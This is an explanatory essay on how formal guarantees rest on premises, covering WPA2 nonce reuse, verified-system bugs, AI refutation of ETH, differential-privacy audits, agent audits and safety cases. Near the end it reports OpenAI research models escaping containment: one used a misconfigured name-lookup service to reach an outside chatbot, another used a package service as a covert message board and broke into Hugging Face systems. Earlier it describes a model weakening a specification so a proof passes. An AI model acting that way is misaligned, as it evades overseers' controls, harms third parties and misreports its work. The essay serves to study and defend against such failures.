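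Vanhoef discovered this flaw in WPA2 by reading code. *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (Vanhoef, 2017) traces the discovery to a question at a PhD defence in 2016 about whether WPA2 was really secure. It seemed to be, given the proofs and the lack of attacks. Later, Vanhoef came across the function that sets the key and wondered what would happen if a program called it again.

Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the attack in 2017 and proposed countermeasures. A year later, they found variants that got around those countermeasures and proposed better defenses. Other researchers then built a formal model that included the counters, the retransmissions and the consequences of repeating a nonce. The model reproduced the attacks when it had no countermeasures, and the researchers proved that with certain countermeasures the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. The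 new proof is more convincing than the old one partly because its model is known to be detailed enough to show the attacks.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that provide one service together, such as a database with copies in several places. The computers have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes, and the protocols for this are very hard to get right. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research distributed systems with machine-checked proofs.

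For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned incorrect results to clients, and others invalidated the verification. Every bug came from a false assumption about something outside the verified code.

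Jones (2017) posted part of a paper's abstract to a mailing list on system safety under the title *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, warned that the excerpt might mislead people and added a passage from the paper. In that passage, the researchers report that they spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the distributed protocols and found none. They found bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which is unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system.

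A specification can be too weak. MIT CSAIL's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the paper, mentions the question of whether a system must carry out each request at most once. Suppose a client asks a bank's server to withdraw £50, gets no reply and asks again. If the specification allows the server to execute both requests, a server that withdraws £100 can still be proved correct.

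The shim layer can violate an assumption that the verified code relies on. For example, the proof might assume that a record is written to disk either completely or not at all, when a power cut can leave half a record. The tools can also fail. If a script reports success after the verifier has crashed, the developers have no proof and may not notice.

The lack of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. Antithesis, a company that sells testing software, describes a similar pattern in Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Raft's formal specification covers the core of the protocol, but programmers still introduce bugs when they implement the protocol in production code.

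The MIT notes suggest testing the specification and fuzzing the interfaces, which means feeding them many random or malformed inputs. Tether's developers tested Isolate, the part of their system most like a shim layer, in a similar way.

### A hardness assumption that was false

Many theorems in computer science depend on conjectures. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Doubling the number of variables would then square this lower bound.

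In October 2026, AI models from two companies refuted it. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, that OpenAI's algorithm has a running time of roughly

2^(constant × n × log log n/√(log n))

As n grows, the exponent becomes smaller than cn for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second algorithm, which an internal Claude model found with no human input. Both results have been formalised in Lean.

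Researchers had used ETH to prove that other problems are hard. Two of these results concern cliques, which are groups of people who all know each other:

- If ETH is true, finding the largest clique among n people takes exponential time.
- If ETH is true, no algorithm finds a clique of k people among n much faster than trying every group, which takes about n^k steps. More exactly, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to k.

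Both implications are still valid. "If A, then B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, so if A is false, B may be true or false. As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH therefore doesn't make the results derived from it false.

The first conclusion is false, because the new algorithm can be used to find cliques. Each person gets a variable that is true if they are in the clique, and each pair of people who don't know each other gets a condition that they can't both be in it. A circuit that counts the members needs extra variables, but their number grows only in proportion to n. The result is a 3-SAT problem that the new algorithm solves in less than exponential time. The second conclusion may well be true, but it now needs other support.

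The refutation has no effect on practical computing. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will beat the method that practical solvers use. ETH also never guaranteed that any particular formula of practical size was hard, so an engineer who concluded from it that a 300-variable problem was out of reach was already relying on an extra premise.

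People believed conjectures like ETH largely because many had tried to disprove them and failed. Gasarch made this point about two similar conjectures in a draft from about 2024, which appears in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), and added that it "is not mathematical evidence". One conjecture concerned how fast a program can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other concerned how fast it can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. According to Aaronson (2026), both were disproved in October 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. The exponent in the running time for the first problem went from 2 to 1.9992, which for a list of a million numbers reduces n² by only about 1%.

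In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow defended theorems based on unproved assumptions and thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove those assumptions soon. One was a stronger version of ETH, which implies a limit on how fast a program can measure the difference between two texts. That limit has since lost its support. Another was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies a limit on how well an efficient algorithm can approximate a problem called vertex cover. This limit is now better supported because OpenAI's model proved the conjecture.

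Franco and Gershenson's PSPACE-completeness result doesn't depend on ETH, and the new algorithms don't refute the belief that such problems have no efficient algorithm.

### The argument over provable security

Most modern cryptography also depends on hardness assumptions. A typical security proof is a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack on an encryption scheme into a solution to a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Cryptographers call schemes with such proofs provably secure.

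Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised the label "provable security" in a series of papers that began in the 2000s with *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They argued that it leads outsiders to expect too much, because a proof covers only the attacks in its definition of security. Some published proofs were also wrong. The original proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, had a gap that went unnoticed for years. Cryptographers later found a different proof for RSA.

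They also objected to reductions that are too inefficient to support the key sizes people use. Suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ operations, and the reduction needs 2⁴⁰ times as much work as the attack. The theorem is correct but useless in practice at that key size, because it rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ operations, or about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

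Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied that the critics misunderstood what such proofs are for, and defended rigorous definitions and proofs as essential to the field. Other defenders accepted some of the complaints but saw them as reasons to do the proofs better. The WPA2 case partly supports both sides, because the proofs contributed to misplaced confidence, but establishing that the repairs were sufficient took a more detailed formal model.

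Proof assistants address only errors in reasoning. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company found a mistake in 30 pages of its own mathematics by formalising them in Lean. One of its protocols had a slightly weaker secrecy property than the company had claimed. A proof assistant would not have shown the designers of WPA2 that their model left out key installation.

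### Proofs about 123 libraries

Until recently, the main reason not to verify ordinary software was the effort required. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, needed years of expert work to prove that it meets its specification. AI has made such proofs much less work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

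*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) explains that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software to find crashes. The researchers turned these fuzz tests into specifications that cover every input up to 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, while a fuzzer running a million inputs per second for ten years would test about 3 × 10¹⁴.

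Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write outside its allotted memory. A failed proof attempt is useful because it can point to the input that breaks the program.

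EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. The proofs show that, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). They don't cover an application that calls a library in some other way, or the same library compiled for a different kind of processor.

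The proofs also don't establish that the output is correct. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy them. This is a logic bug, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Claude did prove a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for the format. This was possible because people had already written down exactly what the software should do, which they haven't done for most programs.

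### From protocols to machine code

Proofs about compiled code remove some of the gaps that Fonseca and colleagues found because, unlike proofs about source code, they don't assume that the compiler translates the code correctly. They still assume that the processor behaves as the model describes. The x86 processors in most servers are harder to model than RISC-V processors, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a whole Linux process on an x86 processor.

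*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) comes closest to addressing the WPA2 failure. It describes using AI agents to verify libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The theorems are about the unmodified machine code, so the analysis can't simply leave out a step that the code performs but the protocol's description omits, the way the WPA2 analysis left out key installation.

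The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because Lean checks them. At 100 lines an hour, reading them would take a reviewer about 30 years. But the result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people still have to review because an error there could make the theorem irrelevant. At the same speed, that would take 260 hours, or between six and seven working weeks.

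### When AI also writes the specification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification services, collected evidence in *The proof is in the spec* that things often go wrong when developers have AI write the specification and the model as well. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that uses Raft. Claude produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, the specifications were nearly always valid in form but scored only about 46% on agreement with the code.

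A specification can also be wrong in a way that makes the proof easier. In another test, researchers asked a language model to formalise the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model wrote a version in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true, which makes the model's version vacuously true, and Lean accepts the proof. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken a statement in this way instead of reporting a bug.

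Asking a second model to review the specification helps only partly. In one study, language model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. If the same model writes the code, the specification and the review, its mistakes may also coincide, as mistakes did in the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested.

The gap between the model and the code is easier to test. Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential fuzzing, which runs the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and compares the results. In one of their examples, an AI-written model of the coordination service ZooKeeper kept old votes that the real code overwrites. A test in which a server votes twice could expose the difference. Agreement on many inputs doesn't prove that the model and the code are equivalent. If both implement the same wrong rule, their results will match on every input,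 so someone who knows what the software is for still has to read the specification.

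## How to audit the premises of a guarantee

Running a formal model and a real program on the same random inputs can expose a mismatch, but it doesn't show whether the program still has the property the theorem guarantees. Data privacy researchers test that directly through auditing, which means attacking the program and measuring whether the attack succeeds more often than the theorem allows.

### A privacy proof refuted by an attack

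Differential privacy limits how much a trained model reveals about any single example in its training data. Take two datasets that are identical except that one also contains an example x. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(model in S, with x) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without x) + δ

and the inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped. A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

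Now suppose an attacker receives a model and guesses whether its training data included x. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker guesses yes. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ)/false positive rate)

The proof puts an upper bound on ε, and the attack puts a lower bound on it. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the guarantee is false for this program.

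In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the published code of a training method called backpropagation clipping. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001 that was about 30 times better than the state of the art. At that ε, an attacker guessing whether an example x is in the training data can say yes at most 1.23 times as often when it is as when it isn't, apart from δ.

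The researchers took one image of a digit, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner to make it more distinctive. They trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one. The attack guessed that a model had been trained on the altered image if the model's error on that image was below a threshold. It made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28.

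To allow for chance, they replaced these rates with confidence limits of at least 4.491% and at most 0.274%. The result is

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) ≈ 2.796

which is 13 times the claimed value. The probability of such a result from a program that met its guarantee is below one in 10 billion. They note that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

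The cause was a mistake in the code. The method limits how far any one example can move the model, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The program handled 4,096 examples at a time and divided each one's contribution by 4,096 before applying the limit. When it set the noise, it divided the limit by 4,096 as well, so it added 4,096 times too little noise. The developers acknowledged the error and began increasing the noise, which makes the model significantly less accurate.

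Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They also suggest a check that takes much less computation, which is to confirm that the sum of 4,096 contributions is no more than 4,096 times the limit on each. In this code, the sum was larger.

### Why a pass doesn't confirm the guarantee

If the attack had failed, ε could still have been far above 0.21, because the guarantee covers every possible additional example and every attack, while this audit used one simple attack on an image chosen from 25 candidates. The number of models also limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can establish. With 1,000 models of each kind, even an attack that made no mistakes would show only that ε is at least 5.6, at 95% confidence.

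Newer audits extract more information from each model. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a technique that gives tight estimates on standard benchmark datasets, so the measured lower limit on ε is close to the true value. This makes mistakes easier to find. An audit that measures 0.20 on correct code with ε = 0.21 will probably also expose a faulty version with ε = 0.4, while an audit that measures only 0.05 on the correct code might miss it.

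*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that trains one model instead of many. The auditor tosses a coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model, and guesses which examples were included. The odds that an example was included start at 1 to 1, and if δ is zero, seeing the model can change them by at most a factor of e^ε. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 55.2% for ε = 0.21. If the model meets that guarantee, the auditor will guess right on 600 or more of 1,000 examples at most about 0.1% of the time, so such a score would be strong evidence against the claim that it does.

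When a privacy audit uses a single training run, the examples in that run act as noise for one another, which can hide a leak. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) and *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) study how much one run can reveal. But even a perfectly sensitive audit would cover only the examples and training settings that the auditor tried.

### An audit of an agent that votes

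A privacy audit can test a theorem's conclusion because a violation shows up within a few thousand trials. Testing an agent that is supposed to fail once in a million runs would take far more trials, so engineers have to test the premises too.

Suppose a company's agent reads a million invoice lines a year. For each line, it calls a language model until one answer is four votes ahead, as in MAKER. If every call has a 1% error rate, MAKER's formula gives a 99% chance of a year without errors.

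An auditor first writes out the theorem with all its premises. Here, the error rate must be at most 1% on every line, not just on average, and repeated calls on the same line must be independent. Next year's lines must resemble the test lines, the software must count the votes correctly, and the labels used to measure the 1% error rate must be right.

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both satisfiable and falsifiable, meaning it could be true of some system and false of another. Their survey also recorded each paper's account of what would happen to the guarantee if the assumption failed. The company should do the same, because the consequences differ greatly. If the error rate were 2% on every line, the chance of an error-free year would drop from 99% to 84%. If the software counted votes wrongly, the company could conclude nothing about the agent from the formula.

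Next, the auditor checks whether the theorem rules out a terrible agent. This guarantee isn't vacuous, because an agent that misread every line would violate it. The same agent would still satisfy a bound on how far it deviates from its own average.

For each premise, the auditor then names an observation that would refute it. The premise about error rates is false if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one on any line. The premise about counting is false if the log contains an answer that the software accepted without a four-vote lead. The premise that the lines resemble each other is false if a type of invoice is common this month but absent from the test sample.

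Ruling out a shared error on one line in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independently sampled, labelled lines with no shared error, by the same formula as for the 300 clean trials. If a person needs a minute to label each line, the labelling takes 5,000 hours.

The sample has to be larger than this, because the auditor also has to recognise a misleading line. If the model gets such a line wrong on 60% of calls, one call per line will miss 40% of the misleading lines, and the sample has to grow to 500,000. Ordinary mistakes, at 1% per call, will add about 5,000 wrong answers. To tell misleading lines from ordinary ones, the auditor can call the model another 25 times on each line it got wrong. A misleading line will almost always get five or more wrong answers in those calls, and an ordinary line almost never will.

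The sample should be as close as possible to real use. Pal and Bhattacharya tested their simulated purchasing agent on the most recent fifth of cases, which is a harder test than a random fifth because the process may have changed. The auditor should also add deliberately difficult cases, such as smudged scans, unusual currencies and invoices containing instructions to the model. They aren't a random sample, so they don't count towards the 300,000, but one misleading line among them is enough to refute a premise about every line.

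Even if the audit finds no misleading lines, the company has to recompute its guarantee using the highest rate of misleading lines that the audit has not ruled out. At a rate of one in 100,000, the chance of an error-free year falls from 99% to 0.023%, and the audit supports a 90% chance of success only for jobs of up to about 10,000 lines. To support 90% for a million lines, the company would have to audit about 30 million lines and find none misleading. It would do better to claim less, or to add a check that doesn't use the model, such as software that tests whether the lines add up to the invoice total.

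Where there are hardly any data, the largest violation can be very large. Pal and Bhattacharya split an agent's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × (accuracy on well-recorded decisions) + B × (accuracy on the rest)

Here B is the share of decisions with too few earlier examples, which reached 12.5% in the purchasing log. An agent that was right on 99% of the other decisions could therefore be right on between 87% and 99% of all decisions.

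### Tests for other premises

Each kind of guarantee needs its own test, and each test has a blind spot:

| Premise | Test | Cost | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift follows an equation with fixed constants | Fit the early turns and forecast the later ones | Sessions several times longer than drift takes to settle | Changes that begin after the longest session |
| The next state depends only on the present one | Check whether history improves predictions on new runs | Enough runs to cover each state with each kind of history | History that nobody recorded |
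| Errors are independent | Count shared errors on labelled steps | About 300,000 steps to exclude one in 100,000 | Rarer errors, and kinds of step not in the sample |
| Test cases and later cases are exchangeable | Rank each new score among the earlier ones | From about ten cases for a large change to over 1,000 for a small one | Changes that leave the scores as they were |
| Beliefs include the truth | Compare predicted and observed rates of harm | About 3,000 harmless cases to exclude a rate of one in 1,000 | False theories that fit all the data so far |
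| The world model covers real conditions | Measure each limit and look for data that invalidate the model | Physical tests in every relevant condition | Conditions that nobody tried |
| The software works as the proof assumes | Attack the unverified parts and look for ways around the checker | Access to the code and the live configuration | Mistakes that the program and its tests share |

The testing requirements assume independent samples, so repeated runs of a few tasks don't reduce them much. The last column matters most when someone else, such as a customer or an attacker, can choose the cases.

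### Monitoring the premises during use

An audit describes the agent as it was when the auditor collected the data, so the company needs monitors afterwards to check whether the premises still hold. By contrast, a monitor like ProbGuard estimates whether the current run is about to end badly. A premise monitor can raise an alarm while the agent is behaving well, because once a premise fails, the company no longer has the evidence that the agent will keep behaving well.

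Some checks are simple and exact. For example, software can compare the model version, prompt, tools and permissions with those in the audit at the start of each run. Other checks are statistical, such as continuously testing for exchangeability or regularly comparing new transitions with a learned Markov chain. Control engineers can likewise rerun their invalidation tests on the latest measurements.

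*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes a monitor of this kind for language model agents. Before an agent acts, the monitor estimates the state of the agent's surroundings and checks whether it falls within the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers certified the agent. If it doesn't, the guarantees no longer hold, however capable the agent is, and the monitor restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

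In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the monitor removes it from the plan. The corridor to another room is dark but within the domain as long as the robot moves slowly. The monitor can also limit which tools an agent uses and how long it works before the next check.

The monitor's yes-or-no verdict depends on an estimate that may be wrong. Suppose the proof limits harm to 0.1% of runs inside the domain, 2% of runs fall outside it, and the monitor misses a tenth of those. Then 0.2% of all runs fall outside the domain undetected. Even if the fallback is always safe, the limit on harm rises to about 0.3%, and two thirds of that comes from the monitor's misses, so the monitor needs its own audit. The paper, a position paper without experiments, lists keeping such guarantees valid as conditions drift as an open problem.

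A monitor's alarm also has to lead to quick action. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an OpenAI research agent broke a containment premise on 20 September 2026. The agent was supposed to have no internet connection, but it used a misconfigured name-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It has since built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but most of the delay in September came between the alarm and the order.

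To avoid such delays, the company should decide in advance when the guarantee lapses. The invoice agent's guarantee could lapse whenever the provider changes the model, someone edits the prompt or adds a tool, a monitor raises an alarm, or a fixed period ends. The company also has to specify what happens next, for instance that people approve every invoice until a new audit is complete.

Frequent model updates can make an audit impossible to finish. If the company can label 10,000 lines a day, 300,000 lines take a month. If the provider updates the model every two weeks, the company can label only 140,000 lines per version, which is enough to rule out only a misleading rate above about one in 47,000. It could ask the provider to keep an old version available, or rely on premises that still hold after an update, such as those about a policy checker.

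### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and records the doubts that remain. For the invoice agent, the theorem would support one step of the argument, and the audit results would support the theorem's premises. One remaining doubt might be that the people who labelled the lines saw the model's answers first, which would hide errors that look plausible.

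Listing the claims separately also shows how doubts add up. If a reader is 95% sure of each of four necessary premises, the chance that all four are true may be as low as 80%. A theorem that gives its conclusion a 99% probability when all four are true can't by itself make the reader 99% sure of that conclusion.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

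OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It adopts safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments for safety, and requires a model to pass one review before OpenAI's staff use it in their ordinary work and another before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. The news report also mentions published test results, outside testing of the most capable models and disclosure of incidents, but no requirement to disclose the premises of a safety argument.

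That omission matters for OpenAI's defence in depth, which combines training for good behaviour, isolation, blocking of dangerous requests, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another is supposed to prevent or limit the harm. The layers reduce the risk less if they tend to fail together, and an outsider can't judge whether they do without knowing what they have in common.

### Outside auditors and their access

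In December 2026, the White House published a timetable that six companies had agreed with the Trump administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

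The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. None requires a company to disclose the premises of its safety claims to the auditor or the public. An auditor who only checked whether a company followed its own standards could approve a claim based on a false premise.

An auditor's access determines what they can test. Tramèr and colleagues refuted the privacy claim by running the training program without looking inside it, but they say their analysis would have been much more complicated if the developers had not released the code. For an agent, the auditor needs the raw logs to tell whether 300 clean runs covered 300 tasks or only ten. They also need permission to rerun steps many times to test for shared errors, and access to the live configuration to test whether every action passes through a checker.

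OpenAI has begun to let some outside organisations evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first. The assessment protocols provide for a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees, and cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

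Laws may set standards for auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for four California bills that had passed the legislature. One of them, SB 813, would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors. Another, AB 1405, would set rules on the registration, independence and transparency of AI auditors. Lehane's descriptions of these two bills don't mention a duty for developers to list the premises of their guarantees.

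### Tests chosen after the results

An auditor with good access can still mislead people by choosing the test after seeing the data. Tramèr and colleagues trained 26,000 models to find the image on which their attack worked best, and 2,000 more to set the threshold. They then discarded all of these models and measured the attack on newly trained ones. If they had reused the old models, some of the attack's apparent success would have come from luck in choosing the image and threshold.

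A company that wants to pass an audit has an incentive to repeat a test and publish only a passing result, which would make a false premise look sound. Suppose a premise is false and the test detects this 80% of the time. If the company runs the test on ten independent samples, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

Repairs cause a similar problem. Suppose the invoice audit finds one misleading line in 300,000, and the company adds a rule to handle it. The other 299,999 lines don't show that the repaired agent is free of such errors. When one fault has appeared exactly once in the sample, a standard estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good is that undiscovered faults affect about one line in 300,000, or about three lines in a year's work. The repaired agent therefore needs to be audited on a new sample.

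The usual remedy is to write down the tests, sample sizes and pass marks before collecting any data, and to publish every result. The plan should also account for the number of tests. If all the premises are true and the auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the chance for each test to 0.25% keeps the overall chance below 5%, but each test then needs more data to detect a real violation.

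### Premises nobody wrote down

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that were supposed to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to 日本時事新聞, the model wrote files to an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages, using it as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The model also reached the internet through this service and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

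An engineer estimating the risk beforehand might have treated the separation between agents and the separation from the internet as independent barriers. This assumes that no shared service could defeat both. The engineer could easily have left that premise off the list, just as the designers of WPA2 listed no premise about key installation.

Auditors can partly make up for an incomplete list of premises by testing the conclusion as well. The attack in the privacy audit measured ε itself, so it exposed the missing noise without anyone having to suspect the problem beforehand. OpenAI now tests containment similarly, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet. If they succeed, some premise is false, whether or not it was listed.

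Such tests rarely reveal failures that require an unusual combination of events. Designing the system so that the guarantee depends on fewer premises helps with those failures. For example, if an agent has no connection to the package service, the company doesn't have to assume anything about what the agent could do with it.
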